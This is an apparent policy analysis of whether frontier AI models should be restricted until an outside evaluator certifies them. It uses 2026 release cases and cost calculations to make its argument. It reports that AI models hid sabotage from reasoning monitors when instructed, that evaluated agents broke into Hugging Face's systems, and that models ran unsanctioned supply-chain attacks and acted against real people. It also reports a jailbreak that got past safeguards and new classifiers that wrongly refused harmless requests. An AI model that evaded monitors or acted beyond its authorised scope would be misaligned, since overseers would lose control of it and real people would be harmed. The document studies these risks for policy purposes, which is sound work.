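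Two outside organizations tested the model before release, with mixed results. Irregular, a security lab, measured success rates of 86% on simulated network attacks, up from the predecessor's 68%, and 72% on vulnerability research, slightly below the predecessor's 75%. The model solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-stage operations. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models when instructed to do it. OpenAI took the more cautious reading of the evidence, although the CyScenarioBench result could have supported a lower rating. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then found the safeguards good enough for release.

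Despite the rating, anyone logged in had the advanced cyber capabilities by default from the start. Only people who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep them, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Security researchers who wanted more permissive models could apply to an invite-only tier, according to OpenAI. In April the company expanded the programme from a pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave the top tier a more specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber (The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes the tiers). Users moved up by proving their identity, which is different from showing that the model is safe, and a model evaluator would have little to add to that proof.

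### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected government and technology partners. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout* (2026), the companies among them maintain critical infrastructure and could use the model to find and patch their own vulnerabilities. This restriction was much tighter than the one on Opus 4, because the public could not use the model at all.

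The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. This finding supported Anthropic's caution but had little bearing on when the restriction should end, because Anthropic's condition for a wider release was that safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, and AISI had measured the model's capabilities.

The limited release lasted about two months, until Anthropic judged its new safeguards strong enough and launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. In the weeks before launch, the US government, AISI and several private organizations worked with Anthropic's own teams to test these safeguards by attacking them, for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

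### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Researchers at Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to senior officials, according to an Axios report that the law firm Steptoe summarized.

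At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that put both models under export control. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Under US export law, giving a foreign national access inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

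Although the order was about nationality, it therefore had the effect of a recall. It was also broader than the evidence that prompted it, which was that the Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The vetted partners who used Mythos 5 lost access too, even though they already had a version with fewer safeguards and did not need a jailbreak.

Anthropic complied but disputed the evidence. It said that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published a fuller defence. In its tests, several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce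 the one exploit.

The disagreement was partly about what counts as a failure of the safeguards. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin between what the model will answer and what would be dangerous. A jailbreak can therefore get the model to answer a request it would normally block without producing anything harmful. The company said this was true of Amazon's finding and described the behaviour as routine defensive work, but *Fable's Return and Fallout* says the researchers obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. (The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, sits on Amazon's board.) Both descriptions could be accurate, because finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it.

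The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this particular exploit added little danger, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have made possible with more effort. Anthropic said the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the order took effect immediately, so an outside evaluator had no time to check that claim first.

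People outside Anthropic disagreed about the restriction. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, sided with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the blanket restriction "highly questionable", and security leaders led by Alex Stamos argued in an open letter that it had taken the best models away from defenders without really reducing risk. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a statutory process for using that power. It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

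### What brought the models back

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when the government approved it for a set of US organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had brought "significant progress" and that the company was committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

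Before the controls were lifted, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* cites Reuters as reporting that the controls ended after Anthropic put enhanced safeguards in place. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, rapid notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It did not say that lifting the controls had depended on these commitments.

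When Fable 5 returned to the wider tier, it was less useful than before it went offline. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions. Anthropic said it would try to distinguish legitimate requests from misuse more accurately in the following weeks.

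The two sides had no agreed scale for rating Amazon's finding. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability. If such a scale had existed in June, the two sides could at least have argued about a score, and a third party could have checked it.

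### GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same problem that month. TechRadar, again citing Reuters, reported that the company delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and at first gave access only to a small group of vetted partners whose details it shared with the authorities. The wider release followed in July.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this preview "government-mandated", but "government-requested" is probably more accurate legally, since Executive Order 14409 made such reviews voluntary. OpenAI may still have felt pressure to agree, because the government had taken a competitor's models offline two weeks before. Neither article mentions an evaluator's finding that led to the wider release.

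### GPT-6 Astra

The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra began inside OpenAI. The company was already tightening its controls after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems given only a general goal.

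OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the stricter controls. It also required the model to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether it respects the limits people set for it, before employees could use it. Astra was deployed internally with restrictions for a period before it was used more widely as a coding agent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The model was therefore in a restricted tier within the company and had to pass a developer's test to leave it.

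By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. In another test, meant to measure how well it exploited known flaws, it found and used two that nobody had reported. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports outside testing in which the model averaged a 59% success rate on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing on the benchmark of that name.

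OpenAI nevertheless judged the risk low enough for release with safeguards, and began the rollout on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Selected organizations got access first, according to OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). Only a small group of testers received the most advanced cyber functions (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)), and Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, was to widen that group later.

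OpenAI based much of its case for release on its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure when it could not solve its assigned task. Sol attempted this in 56% of the simulations and Astra in none.

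Other results in the system card were more concerning. As one safeguard for the release, OpenAI monitors the reasoning that Astra writes out before it acts, but Astra was much better than Sol at controlling this reasoning. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), Astra followed instructions about form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When testers told it to hide sabotage, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI gave more weight to the evidence that Astra was less likely to misbehave, and released it. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

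AISI's evaluation is a reason to take that note seriously. On 28 September the institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise a target through software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rates at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the figures do not show how often the released product would do this.

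OpenAI had presented Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, but Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's scenario. The two organizations used different tasks, so both results can be correct. A developer that chooses its own tests can easily miss a setting in which its model behaves badly, even if it tests in good faith.

AISI published its report 25 days after the rollout began, but the result was public earlier. The software security company Socket had discussed it by 8 September in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI may well have known the result before launch, because AISI had a pre-release version. No rule required OpenAI to wait for the result or respond to it.

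AISI also found a problem with Mythos 5 after the model's release. It ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted. The pre-launch testers had spent their thousands of hours on whether users could get past Fable 5's safeguards, but these actions occurred without a malicious user.

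### How the cases compare

| Release | Restriction | Who decided | Part played by outsiders | How long | What widened access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Help with CBRN weapons | Anthropic | Bug bounty | No end date | The public had access from launch; Anthropic later exempted some users from the classifiers |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Frequent use of risky cyber functions | OpenAI | Irregular and Apollo tested the model | About two months until the large expansion | Users' proof of identity |
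| Claude Mythos Preview | The whole model, except for selected partners | Anthropic | AISI tested its cyber capabilities | About two months | Anthropic's judgement of the safeguards on Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 | The whole model | Commerce Department | Amazon reported a jailbreak; US officials tested the safeguards | 19 days | A new classifier, then the government's decision |
| Mythos 5 | The whole model | Commerce Department | None specific to Mythos 5 before the order | 14 days for some US organizations | The government's approval |
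| GPT-5.6 | General release | OpenAI, at the government's request | Government preview | Until July | General release by OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Some internal work, then advanced cyber functions | OpenAI | Irregular and AISI tested the model | 27 days from first warning to rollout; cyber limits continued after it | OpenAI's judgement of its safeguards |

### Was the lifting of the Fable 5 order a certificate?

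Of these cases, the return of Fable 5 came closest to certification. The Commerce Department is outside Anthropic, its decision removed the legal barrier to the wider tier, and researchers from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards. If the department lifted the controls because of what CAISI found, one could fairly call that finding a certificate.

CAISI's favourable opinion probably doesn't explain why the government lifted the order. According to Anthropic, the opinion covered the old safeguards as well as the new ones, and the government had imposed the order while the old ones were in place. The new classifier and the negotiations explain the decision better, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June refers to the negotiations. CAISI also belongs to the department that issued the order, so its finding was external to Anthropic but not independent of the body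 that had to decide.

Even if the lifting of the restrictions does not count, the pattern holds only for these two American companies. China's filing rule for public chatbots is much closer to a certificate. The American cases also cannot show that certificates would work badly, because no evaluator had the power to issue one.

However, an outside report did lead to the closure of a tier. Fable 5 was shut down worldwide three days after launch because of a report from Amazon, which was not an appointed evaluator and had no formal power over the model. The thousands of hours of testing before launch did not protect Anthropic from the order.

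## Arguments for and against restricting by default

When a developer decides for itself that a model is safe enough for a wider tier, anyone who disagrees has to find a problem and persuade somebody to act on it. Supporters of restriction by default want the developer to have to persuade an external evaluator that the model is safe enough before moving it to a wider tier.

### Who should carry the burden of proof

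Akash Wasil, who writes on AI policy, made the case in an essay, *Shifting the burden of proof*. He was objecting to a view he had heard from others in the field, that companies should be free to deploy a model as long as independent testers can't find anything wrong with it. His argument has three premises:

1. The worst outcome of releasing a dangerous model, which he takes to be the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity, is far worse than the loss from deploying safe AI some years later.
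2. Tests may miss dangerous capabilities, or a model's tendency to deceive the people testing it.
3. Developers have more money, expertise and access to the models than independent testers do.

He concludes that developers should have to present evidence that a model is safe, and that a government or government-approved body should review it.

One reply is that nobody knows how to prove a model safe, so the rule would amount to a ban. Wasil partly agrees: he didn't think anyone yet knew concretely what evidence would be enough, and he wanted to err on the side of caution until companies worked it out. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a less absolute standard. The regulator would set a threshold for each kind of risk, and the developer would have to show that its activities keep each risk below its threshold. The paper's illustrative thresholds include 1 in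 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The approach comes from fields such as nuclear power, where a reactor design must have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

Unlike the nuclear figure, the AI figures have no unit of time, so a developer trying to meet the biological threshold would first need to know whether 1 in 100,000 applies to each model, each year or the whole industry. Such a number is also much harder to produce for an AI system than for a reactor. Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. In 2024 they knew of no findings about the internal workings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and of few formal guarantees for frontier systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*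 (2026) describes a growing focus on showing that a system is safe enough to deploy, but still lists getting developers to apply comparable criteria for acceptable risk as an unsolved problem.

Wasil's least controversial premise is that developers know most. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) rates this as likely, and adds that some of the knowledge may be hard to pass on even if the law requires sharing. But this premise alone doesn't justify restriction by default, because a law could make developers hand over everything they know and still let them release the model while the evaluator reads it. Restriction by default also requires developers to keep a model restricted when the evidence is inconclusive. To justify that, Wasil needs his premise about the stakes, which is much easier to accept for a model that might help cause a pandemic than for one whose worst plausible misuse is a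 wave of fraud. Measuring how much a particular model adds to what attackers can already do would help an evaluator tell which kind it is.

### Defaults that make a developer disclose

A theory from contract law offers a more direct argument for restriction based on the developer's knowledge. Default rules fill the gaps in contracts. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner pointed out that some defaults are deliberately worse than what most parties would have chosen, and called these "penalty defaults". They can be useful because a party that knows more than the other has to reveal something to escape them. Suppose a factory sends a broken machine part away by courier, and only the factory knows that each day of delay will cost it $50,000. If the courier by default owes nothing for such losses, the factory has to mention the $50,000 to get better terms. The courier can then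 take more care or charge more.

*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) applies the idea to regulation. A harsh rule applies unless a firm gets approval for an alternative that, ideally, protects the environment at least as well. One of its examples is the "statutory hammer" in US hazardous waste law. Congress banned land disposal of untreated hazardous waste from fixed dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then, so the industry had a reason to want the agency to finish on time. Under deemed approval, by contrast, a company gains if the agency is late.

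Applied to AI, the argument is that a developer that wants the wider tier, and can reach it only by giving an evaluator evidence, will produce the evidence. Take a developer that would earn an extra $100 million from the wider tier, would spend $5 million on producing the evidence, and has a 60% chance of satisfying the evaluator. Under restriction by default, producing the evidence is worth

0.6 × $100 million − $5 million = $55 million.

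Under permission by default, the developer already has the $100 million. Gathering the same evidence would cost it $5 million and create a 40% chance of losing the $100 million through an adverse finding that closes the tier. On average, the developer is $45 million better off if it doesn't gather the evidence.

Environmental law provides some support for this reasoning. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, blames gaps in scientific knowledge of industrial harm partly on laws that don't require firms to assess it and that regulate firms more if they do. Cranor, in *Information Generation and Use Under Proposition 65*, considers a California law reasonably effective at reducing exposure to toxic substances, partly because it puts a burden of proof on firms. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* finds that disclosure requirements show the most promise when they work through legal mechanisms,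 and that persuasion and economic pressure do not drive changes in behaviour.

However, a penalty default mostly brings out information that helps the party disclosing it. A developer with an alarming result also wants the wider tier, so it has a reason to submit only the tests that went well. The default also works only if the restriction is a burden. A company that earns most of its money from a few large customers, or mainly wants the model for its own research, might be comfortable in the restricted tier for a long time. And if the certification standard is out of reach, the 60% in the example falls to zero and the developer has no reason to spend the $5 million. Karkkainen reports a related worry about negotiated regulation generally, that powerful firms will game the bargaining and skew the results.

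*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests, more optimistically, that a duty to show safety would encourage developers to release models in phases, which could make oversight more reliable. It adds that governments would have to build the capacity to evaluate companies' claims. The argument rests on the doubtful premise that developers would be candid. Comparing what developers submit with what independent testers later find in the same models would help check this premise, and AISI's results on Astra already allow such a comparison.

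### What a clean test result is worth

Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had eroded seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights that landed safely. Feynman thought those landings didn't guarantee that the next flight would be safe, because nobody completely understood the erosion. Similarly, an AI test may find nothing because the model is safe or because the test is weak, and permission by default allows deployment in both cases.

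Passing a test is some evidence that a model is safe, and how much depends on the share of dangerous models the test catches. Suppose 10% of the models at some level of capability are dangerous, and a test never flags a safe one. If the test catches 80% of the dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If it catches only 20%, the chance is about 8%, little better than the 10% before the test.

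Weak tests are also a problem for certificates. Customers learn very little from a certificate based on a weak test, but it may make them more trusting than they would be without one. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is biased towards scenarios that people have already imagined. It compares this to the financial stress tests run before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. If evaluators can't do better with more time, keeping a model in the restricted tier while they work adds little safety.

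It therefore matters whether waiting produces better evidence, and researchers can test this. Wasil and colleagues suggest training perhaps 100 models that behave identically on a set of inputs, although some would disobey instructions when they believed nobody was watching. A developer would then have to identify those models. External evaluators could do the same exercise, once in two days and again in ten weeks. If they caught no more deceptive models in ten weeks than in two days, the argument for making developers wait would be much weaker.

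### Harms that cannot be undone

A developer can release a restricted model later, but nobody can reverse a pandemic or recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If one mistake is correctable and the other is permanent, the default should guard against the permanent one. This argument does not depend on disaster being likely, although the probability strongly affects how much delay it can justify.

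Delay can also do permanent harm. If a model would have helped a hospital find a flaw before criminals did, releasing it a month later doesn't undo the attack. Developers can also withdraw hosted models within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so the argument that release can do irreversible harm applies fully only to released weights and to harm that happens before anyone notices it. Carpenter and Ezell add that a horrific result in a worst-case exercise should not by itself trigger the most restrictive response, and that the exercise must also consider humanity's best response. But they also warn that the most severe risks might create conditions that are hard to escape.

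The disagreement is mostly about hosted models, and it turns on how much damage a bad model does before its developer withdraws it. We would learn more about that from records of how long misuse goes undetected, and how long withdrawal takes after detection, than from further arguments about the worst case.

### Whether AI resembles the products that regulators approve

Supporters of restriction often point to other industries. Sexton (2026), setting out Third Way's vetting proposal in *Check Before Launch*, says that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the regulator doesn't approve it before sale. Medicines are a much better example. Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the Food and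 Drug Administration (FDA), and Ezell have examined whether the comparison holds.

Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's method approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may move to the next stage. This veto makes the testing more thorough, because the regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would. Drug companies also have an incentive to behave well with the regulator, since they will need its approval for other products. But Carpenter and Ezell think the method relies on conditions that frontier AI may not meet.

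| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A defined product | Usually a particular molecule | Fine-tuning, or new software around a model, can change its risks |
| Measurable risk | Known harms such as liver damage, often frequent enough for statistics | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Observable conduct | Drugs under study are registered, and hospitals and funders see the trials | Developers share little and document their tests inconsistently |
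| Enforceable bans | Insurers and licensed prescribers keep most unapproved drugs out of ordinary use | Small or foreign developers might build models without reporting them |

If approval regulation needs these conditions and frontier AI lacks them, copying the FDA won't work. Carpenter and Ezell see enforcement and the lack of good risk indicators as the biggest obstacles. They take no position on whether approval regulation is the best policy even for drugs.

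Defining the product is harder for tiers than for a single approval. If an evaluator has certified a model to answer one question at a time for 1,000 vetted users, somebody has to decide whether adding a longer memory or access to a web browser makes it a new product. Companies that deploy a model may also change its safeguards, and they often lack the developer's inside knowledge when they test the result.

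Carpenter and Ezell themselves give the best reply, that regulation can create some of these conditions. Drug law helped define what counts as a new drug, and regulated firms set up compliance departments, which make them easier to observe. In 1906 the federal government could only inspect most drugs and remove them after they were on sale. It began reviewing drugs before marketing in the 1930s and made proof that they work mandatory in 1962. For AI, the owners of large data centres can probably see the biggest training runs even if developers don't report them. Carpenter and Ezell say explicitly that their argument does not prove that such regulation is impossible.

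Drug regulation doesn't meet its own conditions perfectly either. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

Most of the missing conditions are also a problem for permission by default. A government that can't measure a model's risks before release will struggle to show afterwards that those risks justify closing a tier, and it can't restrict a model that it doesn't know exists. Wide use produces incident reports that a small restricted tier would not, but reports of the rarest and worst harms may come too late. Carpenter and Ezell have therefore shown that restriction would be hard to run, but not that permission by default would be easier. For better evidence, several evaluators could test the same model without seeing each other's results to find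 out whether they agree, and governments could check how many large training runs they knew about before the developers announced them.

### Defenders and attackers

Security teams and attackers use the same models to look for flaws. If attackers will soon have equally good tools anyway, through a rival developer, published weights or theft, keeping a model from most defenders leaves those defenders worse off and barely slows the attackers. The security leaders who protested against the Fable 5 shutdown made a similar argument.

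A restricted tier can include defenders, though. Sexton wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get access first, much as Anthropic arranged for Mythos Preview. If a large company in the tier finds and fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the fix benefits. But a volunteer who maintains a small software library, or a hospital with two people in its IT department, is unlikely to get access, and some flaws are in systems that only their owners can examine.

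The weakest premise in the case against restriction is that attackers will soon have equally good tools. If the restriction lasts 13 weeks and attackers get a comparable model after two, defenders outside the tier are at a disadvantage for 11 weeks. If attackers need a year, those defenders lose much less, and those inside the tier get a useful head start. Anthropic's finding that much weaker models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report suggests a short lag, or none, for that task, but it doesn't show how long the lag is for attacks that only the best models can carry out. Evaluators could measure how long freely available models take to match each restricted model on the same cyber tests. This would tend to overstate the lag because it would leave out stolen models.

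### Large firms and small ones

Much of the cost of certification is the same for companies of any size. If that fixed cost is $5 million, it is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion and 10% for one with $50 million. Restriction by default would therefore favour large companies, and a market with fewer developers carries its own risks. Carpenter and Ezell expect large, well-funded developers to cope better with heavy reporting requirements. They also argue that the main expense of approval regulation is the required experiments, not the agency's decision, so a faster agency would solve only part of the problem.

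Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, as the FRONTIER Act does with its revenue thresholds, and few small companies can afford to train a frontier model anyway. But if training becomes cheap enough for small companies to build dangerous models, a revenue-based exemption would exclude the models the rule was meant to cover. Public money for testing would help small developers without creating this gap.

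Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can keep track of them. If they are right, some of the concentration that critics fear would make restriction easier to run.

Training costs already concentrate the AI market, and how much a certification requirement would add to this is unclear. Researchers could find out by comparing the full cost of certification, including sales lost while waiting, with the cost of building the model, and by checking whether new developers stop entering the market once the rule applies.

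### Moving, splitting and relabelling

Developers could avoid the default by moving to a country without it. Carpenter and Ezell think lower-cost regulation elsewhere might attract laboratories and data centres. They think harmonizing rules internationally is far more important for AI than for medicines, because harm from AI can spread across borders.

A company gains little by moving its laboratory if the rule depends on where it offers its product. China's filing rule already works this way, and an American rule could too, at least for hosted models. Published weights would still cross the border easily. Carpenter and Ezell also give an example of regulation becoming stricter under competition. European countries long had looser approval rules for medicines than the United States, but they moved towards American standards. The comparison is limited because medicines, unlike AI models, can't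 be distributed over the internet.

Developers can also avoid a certification rule without relocating. A company could split a large upgrade into six small ones and argue that none of them needs a new certificate. Or it could sign up two million people as testers and call the release a research preview. A regulator can make this harder by defining tiers by the number of users and the capabilities they get, and by counting the combined effect of successive changes. It would still need someone to check the numbers, and the companies have more staff to study the wording of the rule than the regulator does.

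These objections all depend on avoidance costing developers less than compliance. Whether relocating costs less depends on how much of a developer's revenue comes from the countries with the rule. To look for splitting and relabelling, regulators could check whether previews grow larger and updates become smaller and more frequent after a rule takes effect.

### Political gatekeepers

Whoever decides when a tier opens can use that power for purposes other than safety. Discussing the Fable 5 suspension, Sexton asks whether the administration would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similar in capability, the same way, or whether it was predisposed to punish Anthropic after falling out with the company over military matters. He has no direct evidence of the motive but, as he says, decisions that depend on relationships at least look political, and customers then can't rely on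 them as judgements about safety.

Sexton nevertheless supports mandatory vetting, because he thinks the White House already has a veto in practice and a statutory process would make its use more predictable. Leaving everything to developers would similarly depend on the discretion of a few executives. Hatheway objects to this in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), but she doesn't think a federal review designed with the industry would be better. She would prefer a network of independent research institutes with their own computing resources and stable funding.

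Restriction by default makes political abuse easier in one respect, because an official who wants to hurt a company can simply delay its application. Under permission by default, the official would have to issue an order and, under a law like the FRONTIER Act, justify it. The company could then challenge those reasons in court. A delay comes with no stated reasons to challenge, and an overworked agency can always offer an innocent explanation for it. Sexton supports a budget of at least $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing centre, which now has $15 million. The larger budget would remove some of those explanations.

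So Sexton's side has to show that a formal process would constrain politicians more than the current informal one does. Publishing how long each application waited would be a good start. If comparable models from different developers waited very different lengths of time, and the evaluators' technical questions didn't explain the difference, the critics would have a strong case.

### Use inside the company

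All of these arguments concern who may use a model outside the company that built it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents were being tested, so a rule about which customers may use a model would not have stopped them.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes the more general objection, which concerns companies' internal use of their own models. When a company releases a model, the public can see at least some of its problems, and companies often respond. Outsiders can't see what happens during internal use. Internal systems may also have fewer safeguards and more permissions, and companies can use them to speed up research on the next generation of models. If much of the danger comes from internal use, restricting release won't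 remove it.

Restricting release might increase the risk from unreleased models. A developer waiting for a certificate could still run its best model internally and would have a strong incentive to use it, which would widen the gap between what the company has and what the public knows about. Certification would also require more testing of dangerous abilities, and the agents reached Hugging Face during that kind of testing.

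The restriction could be extended to internal use. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring a licence to develop a model, which would do this. *Taking control* (2023) went further, proposing to prohibit development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety. Either rule would be more intrusive and harder to enforce than a restriction on release. Restricting only release can still be worthwhile, even if it doesn't address every danger, because far more people can misuse a model that has millions of outside users.

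There is no good estimate of how much of the risk arises before release. A public record that separates incidents in testing, internal use and customer use would help. It would have to be mandatory, since companies have little reason to report internal incidents voluntarily. One serious break-in during a test is enough to show that the restricted tier can't be treated as safe, but it doesn't show that most of the danger arises there.

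### Early rules that change often

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) would rather have companies adopt rough safety practices early and improve them as they learn, the way they develop their products. He describes one group that would delay AI until risk management is mature enough to give high assurance, and another that would delay regulation until then. He finds both delays unattractive because he thinks mature risk management could take decades.

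Karnofsky's main example is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a certain capability, the company will apply certain safeguards. Google DeepMind called its 2024 framework for such commitments exploratory and expected it to evolve. Karnofsky accepts that early versions will often be vague and poorly justified. He thinks critics should focus instead on how often companies revise them, and whether companies list the open questions and eventually resolve them. He also thinks governments should encourage quick development and revision and avoid fixing the details too soon.

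While the rules are still rough, a government could take Karnofsky's approach with either default. For instance, it might restrict only models with advanced cyber capabilities, under a provisional standard that it reviews every six months. That would answer some of Carpenter and Ezell's concerns, since they also expect regulators to learn from experience. It would not satisfy Wasil, who wants evidence of safety before release.

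Learning by revision works best when mistakes are frequent enough to learn from and small enough to survive, which is true of jailbreaks but not of engineered pandemics. Companies can also use revisions to weaken their rules, especially when a competitor is about to release something better. Karnofsky's case therefore depends on companies revising their rules in response to evidence rather than release schedules. The companies' frameworks are public, so anyone can check this by comparing the date and direction of each change with the incidents and product launches around it.

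## Calculating which default costs less

Many of the arguments about defaults depend on how much would be lost under each one. The short calculation below helps show which facts matter most. It is an original illustration, not a published result, and its inputs are round numbers picked for convenience rather than estimates for any real system.

An AI system that an external evaluator has not yet reported on has a probability p of being unsafe in the wider tier. Each month, an unsafe system in that tier has a probability h of causing a disaster with losses of L. A safe system provides B more benefit a month in the wider tier than in the restricted tier. The evaluator needs d months to reach a finding.

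### If the developer can recall the system

Suppose the developer hosts the system and closes the wider tier as soon as the evaluator finds against it. Both defaults then lead to the same access after the finding, whether it is right or wrong, so they differ only during the wait. Each month of waiting costs p × h × L in expected harm under permission, and (1 − p) × B in lost benefit under restriction. Restriction therefore costs less when

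p × h × L > (1 − p) × B.

Let p be 5%, h 2%, L $100 billion and B $200 million. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.02 × $100 billion = $100 million a month, and the lost benefit is 0.95 × $200 million = $190 million a month, so permission costs $90 million a month less. A longer wait raises both costs in proportion, so permission still costs less, and over three months the difference is $270 million.

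### If nobody can recall it

Now suppose that opening the wider tier means publishing the model's weights, so that under permission every unsafe system stays in circulation whatever the evaluator finds. Restriction keeps back the share s of unsafe systems that the evaluator catches. In exchange, every safe system waits d months. The evaluator also passes only a share c of the safe systems, and the rest lose a further T months of benefit. If H is the expected harm over the life of an unsafe release, restriction costs less when

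p × s × H > (1 − p) × B × (d + (1 − c) × T).

Suppose the evaluator takes three months, catches 80% of unsafe systems and passes 90% of safe ones, and the benefits last 24 months after the finding. A 2% monthly chance of disaster adds up to 1 − 0.98^24, or 38.4%, over 24 months, so H is $38.4 billion. Restriction then prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × $38.4 billion = $1.54 billion of expected harm and forgoes 0.95 × $200 million × (3 + 0.1 × 24) = $1.03 billion in benefits. Restriction now costs less, and the only change is whether the developer can withdraw the system.

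Even for published weights, restriction costs less than permission only if the evaluator catches at least about 53% of unsafe systems. Below that rate, restriction delays every safe system while stopping too few unsafe ones to make up for the delay.

### Changing the inputs

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value in the example | Restriction costs less for a recallable system if the input is | Restriction costs less for an irreversible release if the input is |
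|---|---|---|---|
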